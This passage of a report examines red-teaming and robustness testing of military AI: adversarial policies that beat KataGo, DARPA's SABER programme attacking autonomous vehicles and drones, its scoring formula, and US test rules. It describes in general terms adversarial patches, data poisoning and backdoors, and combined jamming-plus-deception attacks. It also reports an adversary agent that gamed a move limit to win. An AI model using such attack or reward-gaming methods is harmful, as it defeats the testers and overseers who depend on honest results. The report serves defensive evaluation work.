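The vision transformer's 467% overstates its resistance, because the team had trained it for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Adapting the existing adversary to beat it took about 410 GPU-days. Its defeat shows that the original network type is not the only cause of the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

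KataGo has continued to improve, and a larger network appeared on its website in April 2026. There appears to be no published test of the newest networks against freshly trained adversaries. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by protecting his early lead. The match tested KataGo's ordinary strength, so it doesn't show whether the ring attack still works. It does give a sense of that attack's power, since Shin needed two extra stones and Wang and colleagues' player could give KataGo nine.

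### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Four teams flew different AI pilots on it in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme (DARPA, 2023). DARPA's *ACE* describes dogfights in 2023 and 2024 between the X-62A and an F-16 flown by a human. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

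Little is public about the programme's adversarial testing. An official release, reprinted in The Stock Exchange's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, mentions flights against "constructive AI red-team agents" (simulated opponents). No public account appears to explain how the programme built these opponents or whether anyone trained them against the AI pilots under test. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials also withheld the AI's win–loss record on national security grounds.

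The X-62A has since flown 27 autonomous intercepts using live infrared data, according to DefenseScoop. It has also flown missile-evasion tests with an AI pilot that Lockheed Martin trained on billions of simulated missions, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. These flights show that policies trained in simulation can control a real aircraft, but not whether they can resist an opponent who has studied them.

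Dogfights against skilled pilots are also weak evidence of such resistance. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years, and nobody is known to have exploited the ring in that time. Skilled players tend to produce the situations that arise in good play, and skilled pilots may do the same.

*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, a 2024 simulation paper, hints at the problem. It trained an unmanned fighter against one scripted opponent, then tested it against eight variants of that opponent from 400 random starts. The fighter came out ahead against all eight, but by much less against some. Its margin depended most on the variants' rule against flying too low, apparently because the fighter had learned to exploit that rule.

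Several differences limit how far the Go results carry over:

- **Physics.** Speed and turning limits rule out many situations that an attacker might want to create, and noise can spoil a trick that needs exact timing. Physics is not a complete protection, though. Tseng and colleagues cite earlier adversarial policies that worked against simulated humanoid robots.
- **Partial information.** Go players see the whole board. An enemy pilot cannot be sure what the AI's sensors have detected, which makes a trap harder to set. But the enemy can also hide and feint, which gives it more ways to create unfamiliar situations.
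- **Few chances to probe.** KataGo's adversary trained on about a million games. At ten real engagements a day, that would take more than 270 years. An enemy would need a captured copy, a good surrogate or luck. Once it had found a weakness, however, its pilots might be able to learn the trick from recordings, as the Go player did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier cases to defend, because the programs are far better than humans and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether AI pilots are similarly vulnerable, but their developers could test this in simulation. The US manual for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems doesn't require them to, because it excludes reinforcement learning.

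### Training an opponent as a test

Testers can have what an enemy usually lacks, which is the policy itself and a simulator to run it in. They can freeze the policy, train an opponent against it, and report how much training the opponent needed to win. Tseng and colleagues call this training-compute robustness. For a policy π and a share p, it is

R_p(π) = the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats π in at least 1 − p of games

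where the opponent may use no more computing per move than π does. Testers can only find an upper limit, because a method they did not try might need less. The record of Wang and colleagues' second adversary shows how to read such a result. KataGo used 4,096 visits and the rule against early passing.

| Adversary's training | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 160 GPU-days | 1% | near 0% |
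| 750 GPU-days | 4.7% | 65% |
| 1,206 GPU-days | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 GPU-days | 14% | 96% |

For p = 0.5, KataGo's robustness is at most 750 GPU-days, and for p = 0.1 it is at most 1,206, or 100 processors running for 12 days. A tester who had stopped at 160 GPU-days would have found no successful attack. A report should include the whole curve, the budget and the opponent's access. It should also give the attack's compute in GPU-days, not only as a share of the victim's training compute. Shares depend on estimates, and Tseng and colleagues later put the 14% at 10%. They can also mislead, as the vision transformer's 467% did.

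Testers should train several opponents from different starting points. Some of the adversaries in the nine rounds got stuck and made their targets look stronger than they were, and the gift attack came from an adversary that started from an early, less specialised version. Each new version of the policy also needs a new test, because an attack may work on one version and fail on another. This could be hard to keep up with, since the X-62A team can update an AI pilot from flight data and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Continuing to train an existing opponent would be quicker than starting again.

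The opponent may also learn to exploit the simulator. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed it dragging out games until they hit the move limit, where it might win on an unfinished board. This happened in 59% of games until the team began counting such games as losses. In a flight simulator, an opponent could exploit an error in the aerodynamics, so testers should try any winning tactic on a real aircraft when it is safe to do so.

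If a policy has to cooperate with others, an adversary posing as a teammate can win simply by sabotaging the task, which reveals nothing about the policy's flaws. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a way to rule out such sabotage. Its adversary still cut one policy's reward from 240 to 4.6 by exploiting the policy's reliance on agents always passing each other clockwise. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that works by controlling only neutral parties. Retraining the victim against them did not protect it once the attacker retrained too.

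Tests that need less computation can come first. An opponent playing random moves beat one older version of KataGo in every game when KataGo played without search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training an opponent, searches for situations in which a policy fails. Its results are only leads until testers confirm that an enemy could create those situations.

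## Red-teaming vehicles and drones in the field: the SABER programme

In the attacks on detectors and Go programs, the attacker had advantages that an enemy may lack, such as a model to practise on. The few field trials of patches against aerial detectors had mixed results, and none involved an autonomous system on a mission. On 29 January 2025, DARPA announced SABER, a programme to attack complete autonomous vehicles and drones outdoors (*Future Program*, 2025).

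### The gap between laboratory and battlefield

According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), laboratory results give an upper bound on what an attack can do, and nobody knows how close an enemy could come to that bound. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the model's parameters and fully controls its input. In the field, an enemy has to steal the model or attack without it, then put a pattern in view of a moving camera and have it work despite glare, weather and changing angles.

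Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages the programme, compared security testing for AI with that for ordinary software in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of slides for prospective bidders. The Pentagon tests software security in six phases, from understanding the requirements to a full attack by a red team. For AI, Bastian found only rough counterparts to the first three phases and none to the last three. The military also lacked suitable tools, methods, test grounds and rules for accrediting an AI red team.

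Bastian told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the system that retrains the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a similar criticism of work on generative AI, which SABER excludes. It argues that testers look for flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact.

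### The vehicle and the drone

DARPA planned two exercises, each using an existing system on loan from its owners. The table combines details from the call for proposals and Bastian's slides.

| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The system's task | Drive across country to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
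| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, probably also thermal |
| Light | Ambient, plus the vehicle's own | Ambient only |
| Movement | Along predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder described the ground system as a RACER vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and the drone as having colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's reply neither confirmed nor corrected this. RACER, DARPA's off-road driving software, finds its way without GPS or a pre-mapped route, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Jamming GPS alone should therefore not stop it.

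Bastian expects methods that work on both the vehicle and the drone to work on new systems too, because the two differ in so many ways. Success on both would be encouraging. But if a patch slows the vehicle and has no effect on the drone, testers won't know whether the angle, the light, the sensors or the movement made the difference. They would need further runs that change one of these at a time, such as driving the vehicle with its own lights off.

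### Why the red team combines attacks

SABER sought four types of attack:

- **Physical** attacks change the scene, for example with a patch printed on material that resists glare.
- **Adversarial AI** attacks use crafted inputs or poisoned data.
- **Cyber** attacks break into computers, for example to steal a model's parameters or alter its training data.
- **Electronic warfare** uses radio or other electromagnetic energy to jam a link or disturb a sensor.

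These types overlap, because an adversarial pattern must reach the model somehow. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that researchers knew various ways to attack such systems but had not fully explored how an enemy could combine them.

Bastian's main example is a drone whose AI lets it finish its mission when jamming cuts the link to its operator. The red team first jams the link, which leaves the drone dependent on its own perception. The team then manipulates what the sensors detect, for example with a patch, to send the drone off course. If the link were working, an operator watching the video might notice the mistake and take over.

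Testing each attack separately could miss this weakness. Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions with no attack. Under jamming it completes 80%, because the AI takes over, and with a patch in view it completes 85%, because the operator usually corrects the error. If the two effects were independent, the drone would still complete about 76% of missions under both attacks (0.90 × 80/90 × 85/90). But if the AI has no defence against the patch once jamming cuts off the operator, it might complete only 30%. Testers therefore have to fly the mission under all four conditions: no attack, jamming alone, the patch alone, and both together.

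Attacks can also be combined over a longer period. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who poisons stored training data so that a vehicle performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. SABER tests vehicles on ranges, so it could miss such a fault unless the organisers included places that look like the expected battlefield. Even then, the intruder may know better than they do which place matters.

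### Why one deceived sensor may not be enough

When a bidder asked whether deceiving a single sensor would count, DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors. A printed pattern that hides a truck from a colour camera may leave it visible to a thermal camera and to lidar, which measures its shape.

How many sensors the enemy must deceive depends on how the system combines their readings and on what the enemy wants. Suppose one attack makes each of two sensors miss a real object 30% of the time, and another makes each report a false object 30% of the time. If the sensors err independently, the results are as follows.

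| Rule for reporting an object | Real object hidden | False object reported |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 9% | 51% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 9% |

It is therefore hard to hide an object from a reconnaissance drone that accepts a detection from either camera, but easy to trigger a false detection. A red team could use the same rule to slow the ground vehicle. If the vehicle brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, the team needs to create a false obstacle in only one sensor. Testers should find out which rule the system uses before they decide which sensors to attack, and should not assume that adding a sensor makes every attack harder.

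### How much the red team knows

DARPA said in the call for proposals that it would not give the red team passwords, ready-made backdoors or the model's parameters before an attack. The team would have to gain access as part of the attack, by breaking into a computer or placing something in the scene. But in the FAQ, published less than three weeks later, DARPA said it would experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It did not explain how white-box access fits the earlier rule. The team may have to steal the parameters, or the organisers may release them for some runs. Hidden-box access, which a bidder called "no box", presumably means the team cannot even query the model.

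Comparing these levels of access outdoors would help settle the disagreement about how much a simulated attacker should have. Access made little difference in RAND's test on digital images, but it may matter more for printed patches.

Measuring the difference would take many missions. Suppose a patch prepared with white-box access makes 60% of missions fail, and one prepared with black-box access makes 40% fail. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 95 missions at each level of access. Four levels would take about 380 missions, or 54 a day in a week-long experiment. Short drone flights might allow that, but cross-country drives probably wouldn't.

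The organisers should also start with the runs that give the red team the least access and work up, or use separate teams. DARPA expects the red team to learn from each assessment, and a team that has studied the model's parameters will carry that knowledge into later runs.

The importance of a white-box result depends on how likely an enemy is to get white-box access. If an attempt to steal the parameters succeeds 20% of the time, and the team uses a black-box patch when the theft fails, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. This is only four percentage points above the 40% rate for the black-box patch alone, so the theft may not be worth attempting. If the enemy has already recovered the computer from a crashed drone, the 60% white-box rate applies.

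### Timetable and contractors

DARPA divided the red team's work among companies that develop attack tools, one contractor that combines the tools into a single kit, and a government team that plans and carries out the attacks. The systems' owners form the blue team. The programme does not cover making their systems more robust, but the red team will share its findings with them.

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' tools in the later ones. The programme takes 24 months, with the first four for preparation and the last two for finishing the toolkit and documents.

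Three awards are public:

- Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026).
- BAE Systems has one worth up to $3.9 million, which runs from February 2026 to January 2028. The contract record, HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids.
- Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

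There may be others, and no public record appears to name the contractor that is combining the tools.

DARPA had expected to start in November 2025. If the 24 months began with the BAE contract instead, the ground experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the eight experiments should have taken place by early December 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation that any has, and there are no published results.

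This silence is weak evidence about how the work is going, because participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance or higher and DARPA must approve every publication. Outsiders may never see figures for a particular vehicle, although DARPA could publish its test methods without naming the weaknesses it found.

### Scoring an attack by damage, time and cost

DARPA scores the red team with a formula it calls the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric:

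ARTE = 1 / ( θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C )

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect what matters in the exercise. A higher score means a better attack. DARPA wanted the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

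Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 8 metres per second, so P is 0.8, with T = 0.6 and C = 0.4. Then

ARTE = 1 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10) ≈ 1.54

If the team makes the same attack much faster and cheaper, so that T and C are both 0.1, the score rises to about 2.22. This is 44% above the baseline and beats the final target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. That might be progress, since an enemy in a hurry needs quick methods, but the higher score does not mean that the attack does more damage.

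The formula has a worse problem. A team that does nothing has P = 1, T = 0 and C = 0, and scores 1/0.5 = 2, which is more than the original attack. An attack beats doing nothing only if

θ_P·(1 − P) > θ_T·T + θ_C·C

DARPA planned to set the scaling after the baseline experiment and could vary the weights between exercises, so it may have avoided this. Anyone who borrows the formula should check this condition, report P, T and C separately, and take the definition of P from the call for proposals. Bastian's slides list the drone's failure rate where the formula needs its success rate under attack, so a more damaging attack would get a worse score.

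Average speed also doesn't reflect some of the worst outcomes. A patch that hides a ditch might not slow the vehicle before it falls in. Testers should record collisions, wrong turns and unfinished missions as well as speed. For the drone, DARPA also intends to consider the human supervisor's decisions, which matters if an attack leaves the aircraft working but gives the supervisor false information.

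### What success and failure would prove

One successful attack in the field proves that the tested version of the system has the weakness and that somebody with the red team's access, time and money can exploit it. That may be reason enough for a buyer to demand a repair. Estimating how often the attack would work requires repeated runs and controls, such as a plain sheet in place of the patch.

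A failed attack proves much less. If the red team tries one patch in 30 independent runs and it never works, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate in those conditions is below about 10%. That limit doesn't apply to a different patch, a different time of day or a more skilful team. The red team had nine months to prepare and a week on site, but an enemy might have years and several captured drones.

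A combined attack can also fail at an early step, which leaves the later steps untested. For example, if the red team can't break into the training data store during the week, the vehicle never trains on poisoned data, and a good result shows only that the store withstood a week of attacks. DARPA intends to test poisoned data pipelines but has not guaranteed that the blue team will retrain on data the red team has poisoned. When a break-in fails, the organisers can insert the poison themselves in a separate run and measure its effect, but the report should then state that the red team had help.

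SABER's exercises can show that an attack on the AI works, but not that an enemy would choose it, because attacks that bypass the AI are out of scope. A red team may break into the vehicle's computer to alter the model's parameters, but may not take over the steering directly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a red team which attacks only the AI, or only the ordinary software, does not properly imitate an enemy. SABER does use ordinary hacking to reach the AI, but RAND and the National Academies committee both suggested that enemies would often prefer simpler attacks that avoid the AI altogether. DARPA could test that by scoring a few such attacks with the same formula.

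A rising score also will not show that the new tools caused the improvement. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with these tools assesses systems better than one without them. But the programme compares the same effort before and after the tools arrive, and the team gets to know the vehicle over that time, which could also raise the score. A fairer test would have another team, with equal practice but only the old tools, attack the same vehicle in month nine.

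### Keeping a red team current

Going by the dates in the BAE contract, SABER ends in January 2028, and its tools will start to become outdated as soon as developers retrain their models. NIST notes that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. It recommends competitions in which people attack real models, but these would be hard to arrange for SABER because its red team works on site and under security rules.

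DARPA hopes to give the results to organisations including the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the army's office for simulation and training. Bastian also wants to leave behind an AI agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try. It could save a new team months, but its advice would be based on experiments on one vehicle and one drone, and somebody would have to keep adding new attacks and results.

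GARD's tools are a discouraging precedent for SABER's toolkit. Development of the original Armory platform stopped in the year DARPA wound GARD down, even though anyone was free to work on it. Volunteers cannot maintain a classified toolkit, so SABER's will depend on a government office with its own budget and staff. That office would also need regular access to current vehicles and drones, which belong to other programmes whose managers may not welcome another round of attacks.

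The old attacks will still be useful as a quick check that an update has not reopened a known weakness. But developers can train a system against known attacks, as KataGo's developers did, so passing is weak evidence that it will withstand new ones. The office therefore has to give its red team time to invent new attacks on each major version of a system, and record how long the team spent on them so that buyers can judge how much confidence to place in a system it failed to break.

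## What US test rules require and how far they are carried out

*DoD Manual 5000.101* is the rule that requires US military testers to attack learned components. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems however the department buys them. SABER, by contrast, is a research programme, so a drone does not have to withstand its red team before soldiers can use it.

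The manual appears to still be in force in its original form. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 but none to this one. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and its newer documents carry that name.

### The attacks testers must try

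A Department of Defense manual requires testers to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction in live fire testing. It also requires "counter-AI techniques" but does not define the term, which may be a general name for the other four. Testers must also consider how an enemy could reach the system through its data, model and sensors.

The definitions of evasion and data poisoning are broad. Evasion is any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into giving inaccurate results, so a tarpaulin over a truck counts as well as a computed patch. A test team can therefore meet part of the requirement with cheap, realistic methods, which makes sense because computed patches have done badly in some field trials. Data poisoning includes tampering with the data that developers use to train, tune or test a model.

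The wording for operational testing is weaker. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and the manual gives accidental and malicious data poisoning as examples. Planners must identify and rank test cases for these conditions. The tests "may" measure the model's performance under attack, but they are not required to.

Several other requirements also affect how testers look for attacks on the drone's detector.

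| Subject | What the manual requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed models | Evaluators consider the effects of converting a model for other hardware | Whether to repeat the attacks on the converted model |
| Retraining | Plans state when and how often developers train the model, and which tests follow | How many attacks to repeat each time |
| Data from the field | The programme manager has a strategy to limit harm from data the system meets in use | How to screen the images an enemy helped to stage |
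| Monitoring | Testers support alerts, detection of changes in the data, and a return to earlier versions | How fast anyone must notice an attack |

The manual doesn't set a pass mark for any attack, and it doesn't fix the number of trials or how much the simulated enemy knows about the model. A programme could therefore record that it had tested evasion after putting five patches from a public collection on a truck, or after giving a red team the detector's parameters and six months to prepare.

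There is good reason to leave this open, because a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date and developers would train their models to pass it. But the rigour of a test then depends on who writes the plan and who reviews it, so cuts to the reviewing office matter more than they would for a test with a fixed pass mark.

### Test data and access to the model

The manual divides a programme's data into four sets. Developers use the training set to train the model and the validation set to tune it. They share the test set with the testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The independent test set shares no items with the other three, and the developers never see it.

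Withholding data keeps developers from overestimating a model's accuracy. Suppose they build 20 versions of the vehicle detector, each of which correctly classifies 90% of vehicles, and test them all on the same 400 pictures. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 93% by chance. The developers will naturally choose that version, but on new pictures it will score about 90%.

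The independent set is less useful for detecting poisoning. Even if it shares no pictures with the training set, the same contractor may have supplied both and could have tampered with them. The manual partly addresses this by requiring test plans to describe differences in where the data came from. Data from a new source would still miss a backdoor unless it included the trigger, but the manual allows erroneous inputs in the independent set, so testers can add pictures with patches and possible triggers. They have good reason to withhold those pictures too.

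The programme manager must also make sure that testers get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations are supposed to help shape the contract so that it gives them the trained parameters, the training methods and access to the developer's computing environment. Testers could then run white-box attacks on the drone's detector, search for hidden triggers and check the training code for anything like Dunnett and colleagues' extra penalty.

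The Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that suppliers may call important data proprietary and refuse to share it with government evaluators. Testers can do little about this if they become involved after the contract is signed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked for rules that involve testers earlier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the operational test policy calls for testers to help shape every programme's acquisition strategy. The developmental test policy had no such provision for major weapons, although officials had drafted one.

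### AI that the manual leaves out

The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's vehicle detector does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover AI pilots, planning assistants built on language models, or, probably, drones that use a vision-language model to choose a landing site.

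These systems still need operational testing under the department's general policy, DoD Instruction 5000.98, but the manual's specific requirement to attack the learned component doesn't apply to them. The drafters seem to have been unsure about the boundary, because the manual tells planners to account for hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

This was a reasonable starting point in 2024 because it covered the methods testers understood best, but it leaves a larger gap now. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes Agent Network, one of the department's main AI projects for 2026, as developing AI agents for battle management and decision support. Most such agents use language models. If these do too, the manual's poisoning and evasion requirements do not apply to their models, even though 250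 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments.

### Two guidebooks and few proven techniques

Programmes generally don't have to follow the department's guidebooks, so GAO left them out of its policy review. The department issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and one on autonomous systems that September.

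The February guidebook concentrates on the AI component, and the September one covers the whole machine, including its links, operators and mission. For the drone, a tester would use the February guidebook to attack the detector and the September one to find out whether a successful attack spoils the mission. The September guidebook recommends model testing to find weaknesses to adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and refers readers to the February one for details.

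The September guidebook devotes about two of its nearly 200 pages to adversarial testing, though it also lists 12 other methods that can help with exploitable weaknesses, such as formal verification and monitors that intervene while the system is running. But the Department of Defense acknowledges that "few proven T&E techniques" (test and evaluation) exist for these problems. It says one cause is that no human may be present to notice a result that makes no sense.

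One method for which it does report results is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which looks for ways that a system can do harm even when every part works as designed. It has four steps, shown here for the drone:

1. Decide which losses matter, such as a friendly convoy driving into an ambush because the map showed an empty road.
2. Draw the chain of control from the operator through the planner to the aircraft, along with the information that comes back.
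3. List the unsafe commands. A command can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. For example, the planner might send the drone away while the truck is still there.
4. Work out what could cause each one. A patch that interrupts detection for ten seconds would end the track and send the drone away.

In a published case, experts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the required airworthiness and safety reviews but before its test flights. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some issues involved unclear handovers between the human and the software, which tests of the network alone would have missed. The analysis covered safety rather than enemy action, and STPA doesn't give the probability of a failure. It can help a team choose which attacks to try,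 but the team still has to measure how often those attacks work.

The guidebook also notes that realistic data on how enemies will behave in a future war do not exist, and that those enemies actively mislead observers. Better techniques cannot solve this problem, so a threat model for the drone is partly guesswork. The department also needs more people who know both AI and weapons testing, because many experienced testers have no training in autonomy and many AI specialists have never tested a weapon.

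These rules are recent. According to GAO, the director called for new guidance on testing AI-enabled systems in an April 2023 strategy plan. The National Academies committee asked for an AI red team the same year, and the manual followed in late 2024. A few months later, SABER's manager found that the methods and teams needed to carry out the rules were not yet in place.

The Department of War's manual for ordinary security testing, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (*DoW Manual 5000.103*, 2026), took effect on 25 February 2026. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that it sets policy and procedures for all of the department's systems. Testing under this manual is the natural place to check whether an intruder could replace the drone's detector file through the update channel. That check should not be used as a substitute for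 testing attacks on the detector itself.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's oldest policy in this area is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which it issued in November 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive requires testing to show that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. This suggests that testing with a fixed set of adversarial patches is not enough, because a real enemy would change the pattern once the first one failed.

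On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due by 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

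The directive's old text has drawn two main complaints. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text lacks specific testing protocols for AI, a gap the 2024 manual partly fills for supervised learning. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon is too narrow and should treat the whole software chain that leads to an attack as a weapon. The directive doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone now because the drone is unarmed, but a wider definition might include its detector if artillery fires at the vehicles it reports.

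NSPM-11's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). It also calls for AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This protects units from a supplier switching off their software during a war. It may also mean that a supplier who discovers a backdoor in a fielded model needs approval before withdrawing the model, so buyers would want a quick way to grant it.

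### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the US manual. It applies to AI throughout defence, not only to supervised learning, and covers a system's whole life from planning to disposal. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI. The US manual is more useful to a tester deciding which kinds of attack to include, while JSP 936 makes it easier to identify who must answer for the decision if a system goes into service without such tests. A buyer could reasonably want both, because a named officer may accept a risk that nobody has measured, and a US programme can test for evasion without anyone having to judge whether the result is good enough.

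### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The strategy organises the work around seven projects (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight, each project has one accountable leader and a tight schedule, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer.

Two other parts of the strategy affect testing directly. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including test requirements. It also aims to give the forces new AI models within 30 days of their public release.

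The power to waive matters because the requirements to test for poisoning and evasion attacks come from a department manual, and apparently not from any statute. By law, the director of operational testing must approve operational test plans for major weapon programmes. On this reading, the board could not cancel a major weapon's operational test, but it could probably drop the attacks on the weapon's learned components. Whether it has done so is not public.

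Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. TrojAI's scans for backdoors took minutes, and an opponent like the one trained to beat KataGo would take about 12 days to train on 100 processors. But a SABER exercise lasts nine months, and security approval and installation must fit into the same 30 days. To meet the 30-day target, a department would need to prepare its attacks before each model comes out and run most of them automatically. It would also have to accept that field tests will finish after some units have started using the model.

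The strategy's Swarm Forge project pairs combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting "with and against" AI. Soldiers who try to beat the other side's drones in weekly exercises might find a weakness sooner than laboratory testers would. For those exercises to count as evidence, somebody would have to record the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, and repeat the successful ones with a control.

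### Fewer people to check the plans

The office that wrote the manual has lost staff. According to GAO, a May 2025 memorandum from Hegseth told the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the civilian workforce and end all functions that were redundant or not required by law. In November, another memorandum ordered the department to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements as part of a wider reform of how it buys weapons.

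The office still reports to Congress each year. Carroll Quade, who signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) while performing the director's duties, said the office continued to provide independent evaluations. But the manual gives the office several jobs that require scarce expertise in attacking AI, including deciding on exceptions for the programmes it oversees and writing the missing procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI. A smaller staff may well take longer over these two jobs.

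In June 2026 GAO reported that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes were on the oversight list. The manual applies to the others too, but it has the director review test plans and approve exceptions only for programmes on the list. For the rest, it leaves compliance mainly to the military services and their programme managers.

A small reconnaissance drone could easily be one of the 95. Its programme manager would have to include evasion and poisoning attacks in live fire testing, but no one in the director's office would have to ask how the testers prepared their adversarial patches. The manager also has a schedule to meet, and a thorough attack can only delay the programme. The manager may still do an excellent job, but the rules would not require anyone outside the service to check.

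### What GAO found in AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the newest evidence on how the department manages AI. The department had 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO examined how well it was carrying out its policy on responsible AI. That policy includes testing and monitoring, but it covers much more than resistance to attack.

GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the answers were mixed:

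- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and some projects were still at an early stage.
- Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four answered that their project's requirements did not match the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to show how the other 368 or so are doing. If the ten were a random sample and three lacked a clear monitoring plan, the true share across the department could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials were also describing their own projects, and those who have identified risks may be more careful than those who have found none. No published survey appears to cover how many AI projects have tested for poisoning or evasion, and what they found.

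Staffing is a clearer problem. The division that helps projects apply the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and the department told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, called this a very small number of people for a department-wide task. Since August 2025, the AI office that includes the division has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

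GAO recommended that the office address the staffing shortage and define who does what in its forum for resolving problems. The department agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October, according to NPR. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding, but the manual requires live fire testing to include tests of learned components for poisoning.

### The case for speed

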